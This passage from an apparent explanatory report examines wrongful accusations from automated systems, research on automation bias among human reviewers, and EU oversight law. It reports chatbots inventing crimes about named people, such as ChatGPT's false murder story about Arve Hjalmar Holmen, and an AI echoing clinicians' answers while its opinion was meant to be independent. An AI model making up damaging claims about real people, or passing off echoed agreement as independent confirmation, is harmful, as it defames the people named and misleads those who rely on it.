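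No published figure shows how many people wrongly lose accounts over such accusations. In 2024, Germany's federal police received roughly 206,000 reports through the American clearing house and judged about half of them irrelevant to criminal law. Some of those may have concerned disturbing but legal pictures, so the figure is not a count of innocent users.

TikTok's figures on removals of every kind show how misleading the available statistics can be. According to Illingworth, users in the EU appealed about 5% of enforcement actions in the first half of 2026, and TikTok reversed 51% of the appealed actions. TikTok reports a precision of 0.97 for its automated moderation. Precision normally means the share of flags that are right, but TikTok counts every action as right unless someone successfully appeals. If 5% of actions are appealed and half of those appeals succeed, the result is about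 0.97 however many of the other 95% were wrong. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 51%, but these figures aren't enough to calculate it.

### Someone else's criminal record

False labels in background reports come mainly from matching records on too little information, which even fixed rules can do. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ordered a TransUnion credit report, which carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell to him, and his wife had to buy the car in her own name. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although it had his date of birth.

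Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than US$60 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not seek damages in federal court over the alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files, and the majority compared them to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

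The dissenting judges rejected the comparison to a letter kept in a drawer because TransUnion's business was selling reports. It had sold reports on nearly a quarter of the group within seven months, so the others faced a real risk that theirs would be sold too. The majority answered that a risk that never came about might justify a court order to stop, but not damages. A company can therefore owe no damages for thousands of false labels until it sells them, which weakens its incentive to find them early. TransUnion later settled the case for US$9 million.

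A prospective tenant has little time to correct a mistake in a screening report. The landlord is the only reviewer, usually has other applicants, and loses little by choosing one with a clean report. American law entitles the rejected applicant to a copy of the report, but the screening company normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and by then someone else will probably have moved in.

Federal agencies have acted against tenant screening companies several times. In 2018 RealPage paid US$3 million over allegations that it had linked applicants to other people's criminal records because its rules required an exact match only for the last name. In October 2023 TransUnion and its rental screening business agreed to pay US$15 million, including US$11 million for consumers, over claims that they had, among other things, reported inaccurate eviction records. The order also required better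 checks on those records.

In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the two agencies in the TransUnion case, withdrew dozens of documents, including its 2021 advice that matching people by name alone was unlawful. The law still requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", so tenants can sue, but companies have less official guidance on what the law prohibits.

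### Crimes that never happened

A chatbot can generate a false claim that someone committed a crime that never happened. Language models produce likely text, so a question about an unknown man may lead to the kind of story that usually puts a man's name in the news. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer included his correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which made the false claims more believable.

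The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer produced the false story. But noyb argued that the false data could remain inside the model, where Holmen could not check for it. He has the same problem as the Dutch parent who could not find out whether a fraud mark was still in some government system.

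No official reviews a chatbot's answer before someone reads it, so the reader is the only safeguard. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT generated a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist using ChatGPT checked the claim, found it was false and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters had suffered no loss. The court also relied on ChatGPT's warnings that its answers could be wrong.

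In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because it believed a Google AI summary that wrongly described him as a sex offender. The description apparently applied to someone else with the same surname. The organisers apologised, but he had already lost the booking.

Suing can also lead to a settlement. The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. They did not disclose whether Meta paid him. Few people falsely linked to a crime by a chatbot have a large public following like his to help them bargain.

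### Who has to prove what

None of the four kinds of accusation passes all four tests for being resolved.

| Accusation | Label removed? | Person compensated? | System corrected or withdrawn? | Fewer false labels shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated work | In part: ACU dismissed some cases, and a court cleared Newby | No payment reported | In part: ACU dropped its detector, and Google updated its own | Better results in tests, but no count of false accusations |
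| Child abuse material | In part: Meta restored some accounts, but Google refused Mark | No payment reported | Not shown | No |
| Another person's record | In part: people must usually find and dispute each error | In part: settlements of US$9 million and US$15 million | In part: the 2023 order covers one company | No |
| Invented crimes | In part: ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen | Unclear: Starbuck's terms are private | In part: web searches replaced some invented answers | No |

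Compensation is most developed for errors in background reports, where a specific law sets a standard of accuracy and lets people sue. These errors are also easy to prove. A tenant confused with a convicted man can use a passport to show that their dates of birth differ. If the tenant has to prove the error, the main burdens are delay and effort, though these can be enough to lose a flat. Holmen could likewise point to his living sons and his lack of any conviction.

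Accused students have no proof as conclusive as a passport. Officers at the University of Melbourne ask them for drafts, notes, editing histories and spoken explanations, according to the student magazine Farrago. These can help, but none is conclusive. A student whose search history shows no chatbot could have used one on a second device, and a student could copy out a chatbot's essay slowly enough to create a convincing editing history. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* describes falsely accused students carrying the burden of proof, so they lose when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for an essay.

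Suppose a university flags 1,000 students, 950 of whom broke the rules, and only 30 of the 50 innocent students kept drafts good enough to satisfy an officer. If students must prove their innocence, the university punishes the other 20 innocent students. If the university must instead find further evidence, such as references to books that don't exist, and finds it against 600 of the guilty students and none of the innocent ones, it punishes no innocent students but 350 guilty ones escape. A more accurate detector would wrongly flag fewer students, but those students would have the same trouble proving their innocence.

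## Which changes to the reviewer's task reduce automation bias?

If the first person to read a detector's false report about a student dismissed it, the student would not have to prove their innocence. Researchers have tried many ways to help reviewers catch an AI system's errors, and several have helped a little. Most of these also make reviewers slower or lead them to reject more of the system's correct outputs.

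Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a remedy makes reviewers reject wrong outputs 10 percentage points more often and right outputs 5 points more often. Among 1,000 fraud flags, 850 of them false, reviewers would clear 85 more innocent people and about eight more fraudsters. Among 1,000 recommendations from a medical system that is right 90% of the time, doctors would avoid 10 more mistakes but discard 45 more good recommendations. A remedy that fails in a hospital could therefore be worth using in a benefits office. Most tests so far come from medicine and aviation.

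### Training, warnings and a second reviewer

In a study of cockpit automation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people working alone with crews of two, under different instructions. Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is useful for false labels because confirming a false flag is a commission error. A trained person can question a wrong instruction but gets no prompt to look for an event that the aid fails to announce.

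The two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced, and just as likely to follow wrong instructions. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang and colleagues had groups and individuals use an AI system to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on it more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. A second reviewer doubles the cost of each check, so an office should want evidence that the second person finds problems the first one misses.

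General training in how AI works is not enough to prevent automation bias. All the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of such training, but those given flawed advice still scored much lower than those who were not. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop in scores.

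Warning reviewers about AI errors can reduce automation bias, and it costs less than a training course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Volunteers first classified 60 samples with suggestions from an AI system that made systematic errors, then 25 more on their own. In the first experiment, some volunteers read that the system was right 80% of the time and others that it was wrong 20% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but the volunteers who read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions.

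They were also less likely to repeat the system's errors once they were working alone. A caseworker who has spent a year with a faulty program could likewise carry its mistakes into files that the program never flagged. A general warning about AI errors also reduced this carry-over in the second experiment. In the third, however, volunteers who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than volunteers who had no AI, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

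### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

Making people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance appears to reduce automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka's team that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, participants who were accountable for either one made fewer omission and commission errors than those accountable only for a separate tracking task or for nothing. A caseworker whose manager asks only how many files she closed is in a similar position to the participants accountable only for tracking, because she does not have to answer for whether the labels are true.

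Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights, and this made no significant difference. Pilots are already responsible for passengers' lives at work, which leaves an experimenter little room to make them feel more accountable. Pilots who said they felt more accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it can't show that the feeling caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

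An office can't order its staff to feel accountable, but it can require them to write down their reasons. However, the pilots tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared, because they would have expected to see them. A caseworker who writes her reasons at the end of the day might likewise describe evidence that was never in the file. It would be safer to copy the date and amount from the payslip while it is open. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1989 study by Tetlock and Boettger, who found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information.

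### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Telling reviewers why a system reached its answer does not reliably reduce automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations failed to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and some in which they made the problem worse. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

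*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* offers a reason for the mixed results. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of checking it, and checking many explanations takes as much effort as doing the task. In the paper's experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify.

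On this view, "high risk because of postcode and recent job change" is a poor explanation for a fraud flag. It may describe the model accurately, but the caseworker cannot check it against the file. "Two employers reported wages for April; the last payslip from the first is on page 4" is more useful because she can find the evidence in seconds.

Giving reviewers only part of an explanation can also help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, presumably because people had to complete the reasoning themselves. Anyone can verify the answers to both tasks with a little work. It is harder to verify whether a claimant meant to hide income, and an incomplete explanation might just confuse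 the reviewer in such a case.

### Deciding before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept an answer. In the version most relevant to false labels, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the system's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. A doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before making a final one.

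The experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) made forcing designs popular in AI research. It had 199 people choose ingredients to swap in order to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. In one forcing design, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they requested it, and in the third, they had to wait for it. Together, the forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

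However, the forcing designs also led people to follow fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Buçinca told Communications of the ACM (*Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*) that participants disliked these designs and that the most effective ones were often the most frustrating. People who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most. Forcing might therefore help an office's most careful reviewers more than the ones it was worried about.

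One experiment about meals is not enough to show that having reviewers decide first protects people accused of fraud.

### Who should go first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. In both groups the AI, a customised GPT-4, could then compare the two opinions and critique each diagnosis. The clinicians had an hour for up to six written cases.

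Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI, which served as the baseline. The gap between the two orders was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial doesn't show that either order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

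The trial did not measure automation bias, so this result does not show that deciding first fails to reduce it. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI working alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so deferring to it would usually raise a clinician's score. In the national benefits agency described earlier, where 85% of flags are false, deferring to the system would make reviewers less accurate. Even in this trial, using the AI as a second opinion lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases, while raising it in 36%.

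Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answers could influence the AI's. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system before asking for its opinion. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the list was meant to be independent. Instructing the AI to ignore the clinician's answers did not always work. Its agreement can therefore look like confirmation when it is partly repeating what the clinician entered.

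The solution is to have the AI answer without seeing the clinician's view, then hide its answer until the clinician has finished. Most fraud programs already calculate a score before any caseworker opens the file, so they would only need to hide the score. But a caseworker who knows that every file in her queue was flagged already knows the most important part of the answer. She could reach her own judgment first only if the queue also contained unflagged files.

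The clinicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. It rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. At those rates, a caseworker with sixty files a day would need an extra hour to hour and a half. The added time would probably be less in practice, because the clinicians' cases took over ten minutes each.

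### The traffic-light trial

Qazi's team, which ran the first physician trial in Pakistan, has tested behavioral nudges, a remedy that does not ask doctors to decide first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports on 72 doctors with training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

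Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it was fallible. Each recommendation then carried a numerical rating and a coloured light. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, had each rated how likely the recommendation was to be right, and the average of the three set the colour. According to the trial's public registration, the rules were:

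- Red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange if it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green only if it was 100%.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the whole chain of reasoning, from the list of possible diagnoses to the next steps. If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones would be about 15 points.

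The published result combines flawed and sound cases, so the figure of 15 is only an illustration. It also combines the effects of the two cues, so a hospital that copied only the accuracy line might see no benefit. Vicente and Matute's first experiment suggests the line might work better if it gave the error rate.

The cues may also not have reduced automation bias at all. A red light gives the doctor new information, that the answer is doubtful according to other models. A doctor who ignored the patient's test results and just followed the light would also have improved. The patient is better off either way, but a doctor who has moved her trust from ChatGPT to the light will be misled when the light is wrong.

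### When the light is wrong

One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also made the recommendations. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If the other two models each rate a recommendation at 80% and GPT-5.1 rates it at 100%, the average is about 87% and the light is orange, whereas it would be red without GPT-5.1's rating.

The trial probably understates this problem. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it would not have given. It may well rate its own mistakes as correct, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Likewise, a second fraud model trained on the same investigators' files as the first may share its errors, so the second model's approval would make reviewers more confident but add little evidence that the first was right.

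A green light on wrong advice can do more harm than having no light. Suppose doctors follow 30% of wrong recommendations when there is no light, 10% when the light is red and 45% when it is green. If the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and green for the rest, doctors follow 17% of them. If it turns red for only 30%, they follow about 35%, which is more than they would without a light. With these numbers, the light has to turn red for at least 43% of wrong recommendations, or doctors will follow more of them than they would without it. A hospital would need to measure how often the light turns red for wrong recommendations in its own cases, since that rate could differ greatly from the one in a trial.

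Du, Liu and Xian (2026) showed in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* that a false alarm causes harm of its own. They gave 214 university teachers the same student paper of middling quality, with a report from an invented AI detector. Some reports put the paper's AI content at 7% and others at 87%. Some also marked four ordinary sentences in red, with wording that suggested a manual review.

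| Report | Average mark out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 7%, no red sentences | 73 |
| 7%, red sentences | 72 |
| 87%, no red sentences | 61 |
| 87%, red sentences | 52 |

Every group of teachers marked the quality of the same paper. The high score lowered the student's mark by 12 or 13 points, and the red sentences lowered it by another nine when the score was high. Teachers also marked down the paper's logical structure, although a detector's report contains no evidence about it. With an 87% score, they were far more inclined to make the student explain how the paper came about.

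Du and colleagues used one paper and two extreme scores. Only 16 of the teachers had ever used such a detector, so experienced users might react less. Even so, a university could easily have teachers decide the mark before they open the report, which is a simple form of cognitive forcing. It could also ask the supplier to remove the red from the report.

### Describing instead of recommending

The wording of an output can matter as much as its colour. Automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early flight simulation in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three quarters of the pilots who used it did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

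Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this difference on 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to send the police only if the man might turn violent. Without AI, participants showed no bias by race or religion.

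The researchers then added a language model that they had trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When it only flagged the call for a risk of violence, neither ratio differed significantly from 1. These estimates were imprecise, however. The result with flags for Black men is compatible with any ratio from 0.76 to 1.65, so Adam and colleagues did not prove that the bias had gone.

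Using flags instead of recommendations also made good advice less influential. When an unbiased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so rose 2.7-fold, but a flag from the same model raised them only 1.6-fold. Members of the public hardly responded to its flags. This change makes sense where the system is often wrong or may be biased, but less so where it is nearly always right.

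In the invented benefits office, the equivalent would be to replace "undeclared income" with "two employers reported wages for April". The new wording goes further than the experiment's flags, which still named a risk, but it has the advantage of being true of the honest claimant.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who misses one finds out immediately, and the airport learns how often its staff miss them. The physician trials also used planted errors, but only during the experiments. A benefits office could make the one-off count suggested earlier permanent by regularly adding invented files with false flags to the queue and making them look like the real ones.

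Planted files would give reviewers of fraud flags the feedback they normally lack. They would also let the office test whether any other remedy in this section worked on its own staff. This would not take many files. If caseworkers confirm 18 of 100 planted false flags, the true rate at which they confirm false flags is probably between 12% and 27%. To show reliably that a remedy had halved an 18% rate, the office would need about 220 planted files before the change and 220 after it, which one caseworker could review in a little over seven days at sixty files a day.

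An office that tests caseworkers by planting wrongly flagged files would also have to plant some correctly flagged ones, because otherwise a caseworker who cleared every file would get a perfect score. It would also have to keep staff from recognising the planted files, since people who know which files are tests will be careful only with those. If managers used the results mainly to discipline people, caseworkers might start telling each other how to spot the tests.

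Planted files would probably measure automation bias well, though they are less certain to reduce it. The students in the space-capsule experiment became more careful after they saw the aid fail, but they used it for hours rather than years.

### Prompts and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to add "epistemic friction", their term for features that make it harder to accept an output without thinking. The tools are meant mainly to counter the strong form of automation bias, in which people know of contrary evidence but follow the system anyway.

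A reflection machine prompts the reviewer with questions. Before confirming a flag, a caseworker might have to say what else could explain two wages in one month, or what is unusual about this claimant. The tool gives no answer, so Jovchevski and colleagues think reviewers are less likely to defer to it than to an ordinary aid. Other researchers have begun to explore this kind of questioning for face recognition in public safety.

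A defeater gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the output. It can cast doubt on the data, for instance by showing that this employer usually reports departures five weeks late, or it can contradict the conclusion, for instance by showing the claimant's final payslip next to the flag. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer the second kind because the reviewer then has to weigh two pieces of evidence instead of accepting one.

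Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may learn to type whatever gets them past the questions instead of reflecting. They reply that checklists carry the same risk and that unpredictable follow-up questions would make it harder to answer by rote. They also note that reviewers shown too many defeaters could be overwhelmed or learn to ignore them all, and that neither tool suits decisions people must make in seconds. A defeater also can only show evidence the office holds.

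Jovchevski and colleagues' proposal is a philosophical argument with some supporting research, and they did not test either tool. The case for defeaters looks stronger, because showing a reviewer the evidence also makes checking easier, which seems to be why explanations work.

### Have officials tried any of this?

None of these researchers tested a remedy on caseworkers reviewing benefit flags or detectives reviewing face matches. The closest test with police is the Dutch experiment on a mock predictive policing system, in which explanations did not affect officers' trust. Adam and colleagues studied decisions to call the police, but clinicians and members of the public made those decisions.

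There is slightly more evidence from education, though not about accused students. Du and colleagues showed how the design of a detector's report changes marks. This suggests a remedy, but they did not test whether teachers would catch more false accusations. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly, but the researchers did not measure whether this caught more errors.

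| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on automation bias | Skitka and colleagues | Fewer commission errors, no fewer omission errors | Cockpit tasks |
| Second reviewer | Skitka and colleagues | None | Cockpit tasks |
| Imposed accountability | Mosier and colleagues; an experiment by Skitka's team | None for professional pilots; fewer errors in the other experiment when people answered for accuracy | Flight simulations |
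| Warning about AI errors | Vicente and Matute | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, but more errors than without AI | Invented medical task |
| Explanations | *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* | Less over-reliance when they make checking easier | Mazes |
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues | Less over-reliance, but fewer correct suggestions followed | Meal choices |
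| Doctor decides before seeing the AI | Everett and colleagues | No clear difference from seeing the AI first; bias not measured | Written medical cases |
| Accuracy line and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues | Scores 7.6 points higher | Written medical cases, half with planted errors |
| Flags instead of recommendations | Adam and colleagues | No significant bias in decisions, but good advice had less influence | Fictitious crisis calls |
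| Planted test cases | Used as a measure in the physician trials | Not tested as a remedy there | Written medical cases |
| Reflection machines and defeaters | Jovchevski and colleagues | Not tested | Proposal only |

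## What do laws require of human review, and do the requirements work?

Researchers have not yet tested remedies for automation bias on benefits officers or detectives, but the law already relies on such people to catch a system's mistakes. The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Stopping a benefit or refusing a loan would normally count. The rule covers fixed formulas as well as machine learning.

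AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions. Laux and Ruschemeier list three: an organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

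### What counts as a human decision?

An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. The invented caseworker had the authority to clear the flag, but she clicked "confirm" without reaching the payslip on page four, so under the guidelines her office probably made an automated decision.

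The claimant would struggle to show this because she can't tell from the letter she receives whether someone spent twenty minutes on her file or two seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the required level of human involvement remains unclear, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one way around the rule. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every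 time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could have been left with no way to learn how her score was calculated, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the judges looked at the whole process of granting a loan, and that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible has real power to depart from the score. This brings the law close to the idea of automation bias, because both concern how far people rely on the output. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with scores below its usual cut-off. Approving only five suggests that staff treat the score as the decision, while approving 300 after reading the applicants' accounts suggests that they treat it as advice. A court can ask for these counts, but it can't ask for a record of a reviewer's state of mind. The counts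 aren't conclusive, because careful staff would also approve very few applications if the scores were nearly always right.

A second judgment, from February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

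Such an explanation could have helped the invented claimant. If the office had told her that it would not have flagged her had its records shown only one employer for April, she would have known to send her last payslip. But the right to this explanation applies only to automated decisions. An office whose caseworkers confirm every flag could argue that people make its decisions, so it owes her no explanation. Adding a reviewer who changes nothing can therefore leave a claimant with fewer rights than she would have without one.

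### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR mostly regulates decisions, while the EU's AI Act also regulates the systems behind them. For high-risk uses, the Act requires human oversight even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, gives examples of high-risk uses, including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. The Act itself also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

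Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
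- stop it.

All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In principle, this is the Act's most concrete protection against a false face match. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. The wrongful arrests described earlier all began with police or people passing leads to them, so the exemption covers the setting where a false match does the most damage.

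Where the two-person rule does apply, its protection depends largely on the reviewers working "separately", but Article 14 doesn't explain how to ensure this. If an organisation shows the second reviewer the first one's verdict, the second signature may add little protection.

The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula or Michigan's MiDAS, which were among the worst cases. Laux and Ruschemeier think the same is true of SCHUFA's scoring system. Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful for a false label produced by a fixed rule, though it has much less detail about what a reviewer should do.

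Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise an exception that lets providers judge for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. One ground for the exception is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment. They object that people may over-rely on a system even if its maker intended it only as support, and that no authority checks the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale. The exception affects fewer of the people discussed here than this criticism suggests, because a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, and most fraud scores profile individuals.

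### Duties that have not started

The oversight duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations.

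A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still developing the rest. Companies therefore have no official standard yet for what "remain aware" requires of their screen design.

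The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU clarified that this rule also covers further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but other systems have no final deadline. If a benefits agency and a bank each start using a new scoring model in November 2027, the agency has until August 2030 to comply, while the bank may never have to. The bank also has a reason not to redesign a flawed model, since a significant change would bring it under the full rules.

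A related duty on "AI literacy" already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change may affect reviewers less than it seems to, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors.

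The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to AK Europa, would move away from the general ban in Article 22 and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations on a final text can begin only once the Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 still applies in its original form.

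### Can anyone prove that a reviewer was unaware?

When Article 14 does apply, a breach could bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the part about automation bias will be easy to enforce. It concerns awareness, an internal state whose outward signs are hard to read, although courts do establish other internal states, such as intent in a criminal trial.

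A single wrong confirmation proves very little about whether a reviewer is biased, because showing a bias usually takes many decisions. Psychologists normally do it by experiment, but re-enacting an office's work as an experiment for a court case would probably cost too much. A standard test of individual reviewers might be cheaper, but none exists for automation bias, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour.

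Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable method for now. A psychologist could examine what the office told its reviewers about automation bias, or look at the time stamps on their decisions. If the invented caseworker confirmed her flags within ten seconds of opening each file, the time stamps would be good evidence that she wasn't reading the files. They wouldn't reveal reviewers like the students in the space-capsule experiment who opened every reading they needed but didn't take in what it showed.

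Automation bias is also hard to detect in decisions that have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider's stated test of fairness is that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, but one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably accept the result, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's percentage. If they accept it, it is hard to tell whether they used their own judgement or deferred to the system.

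The Act also explicitly obliges only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, because it grew out of product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product. This is awkward because the provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system controls how many files a caseworker has to close, whether she is tired, and whether her manager punishes her for clearing people. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that this organisation has to deal with the causes within its control. They call this reading plausible, but it is not settled law.

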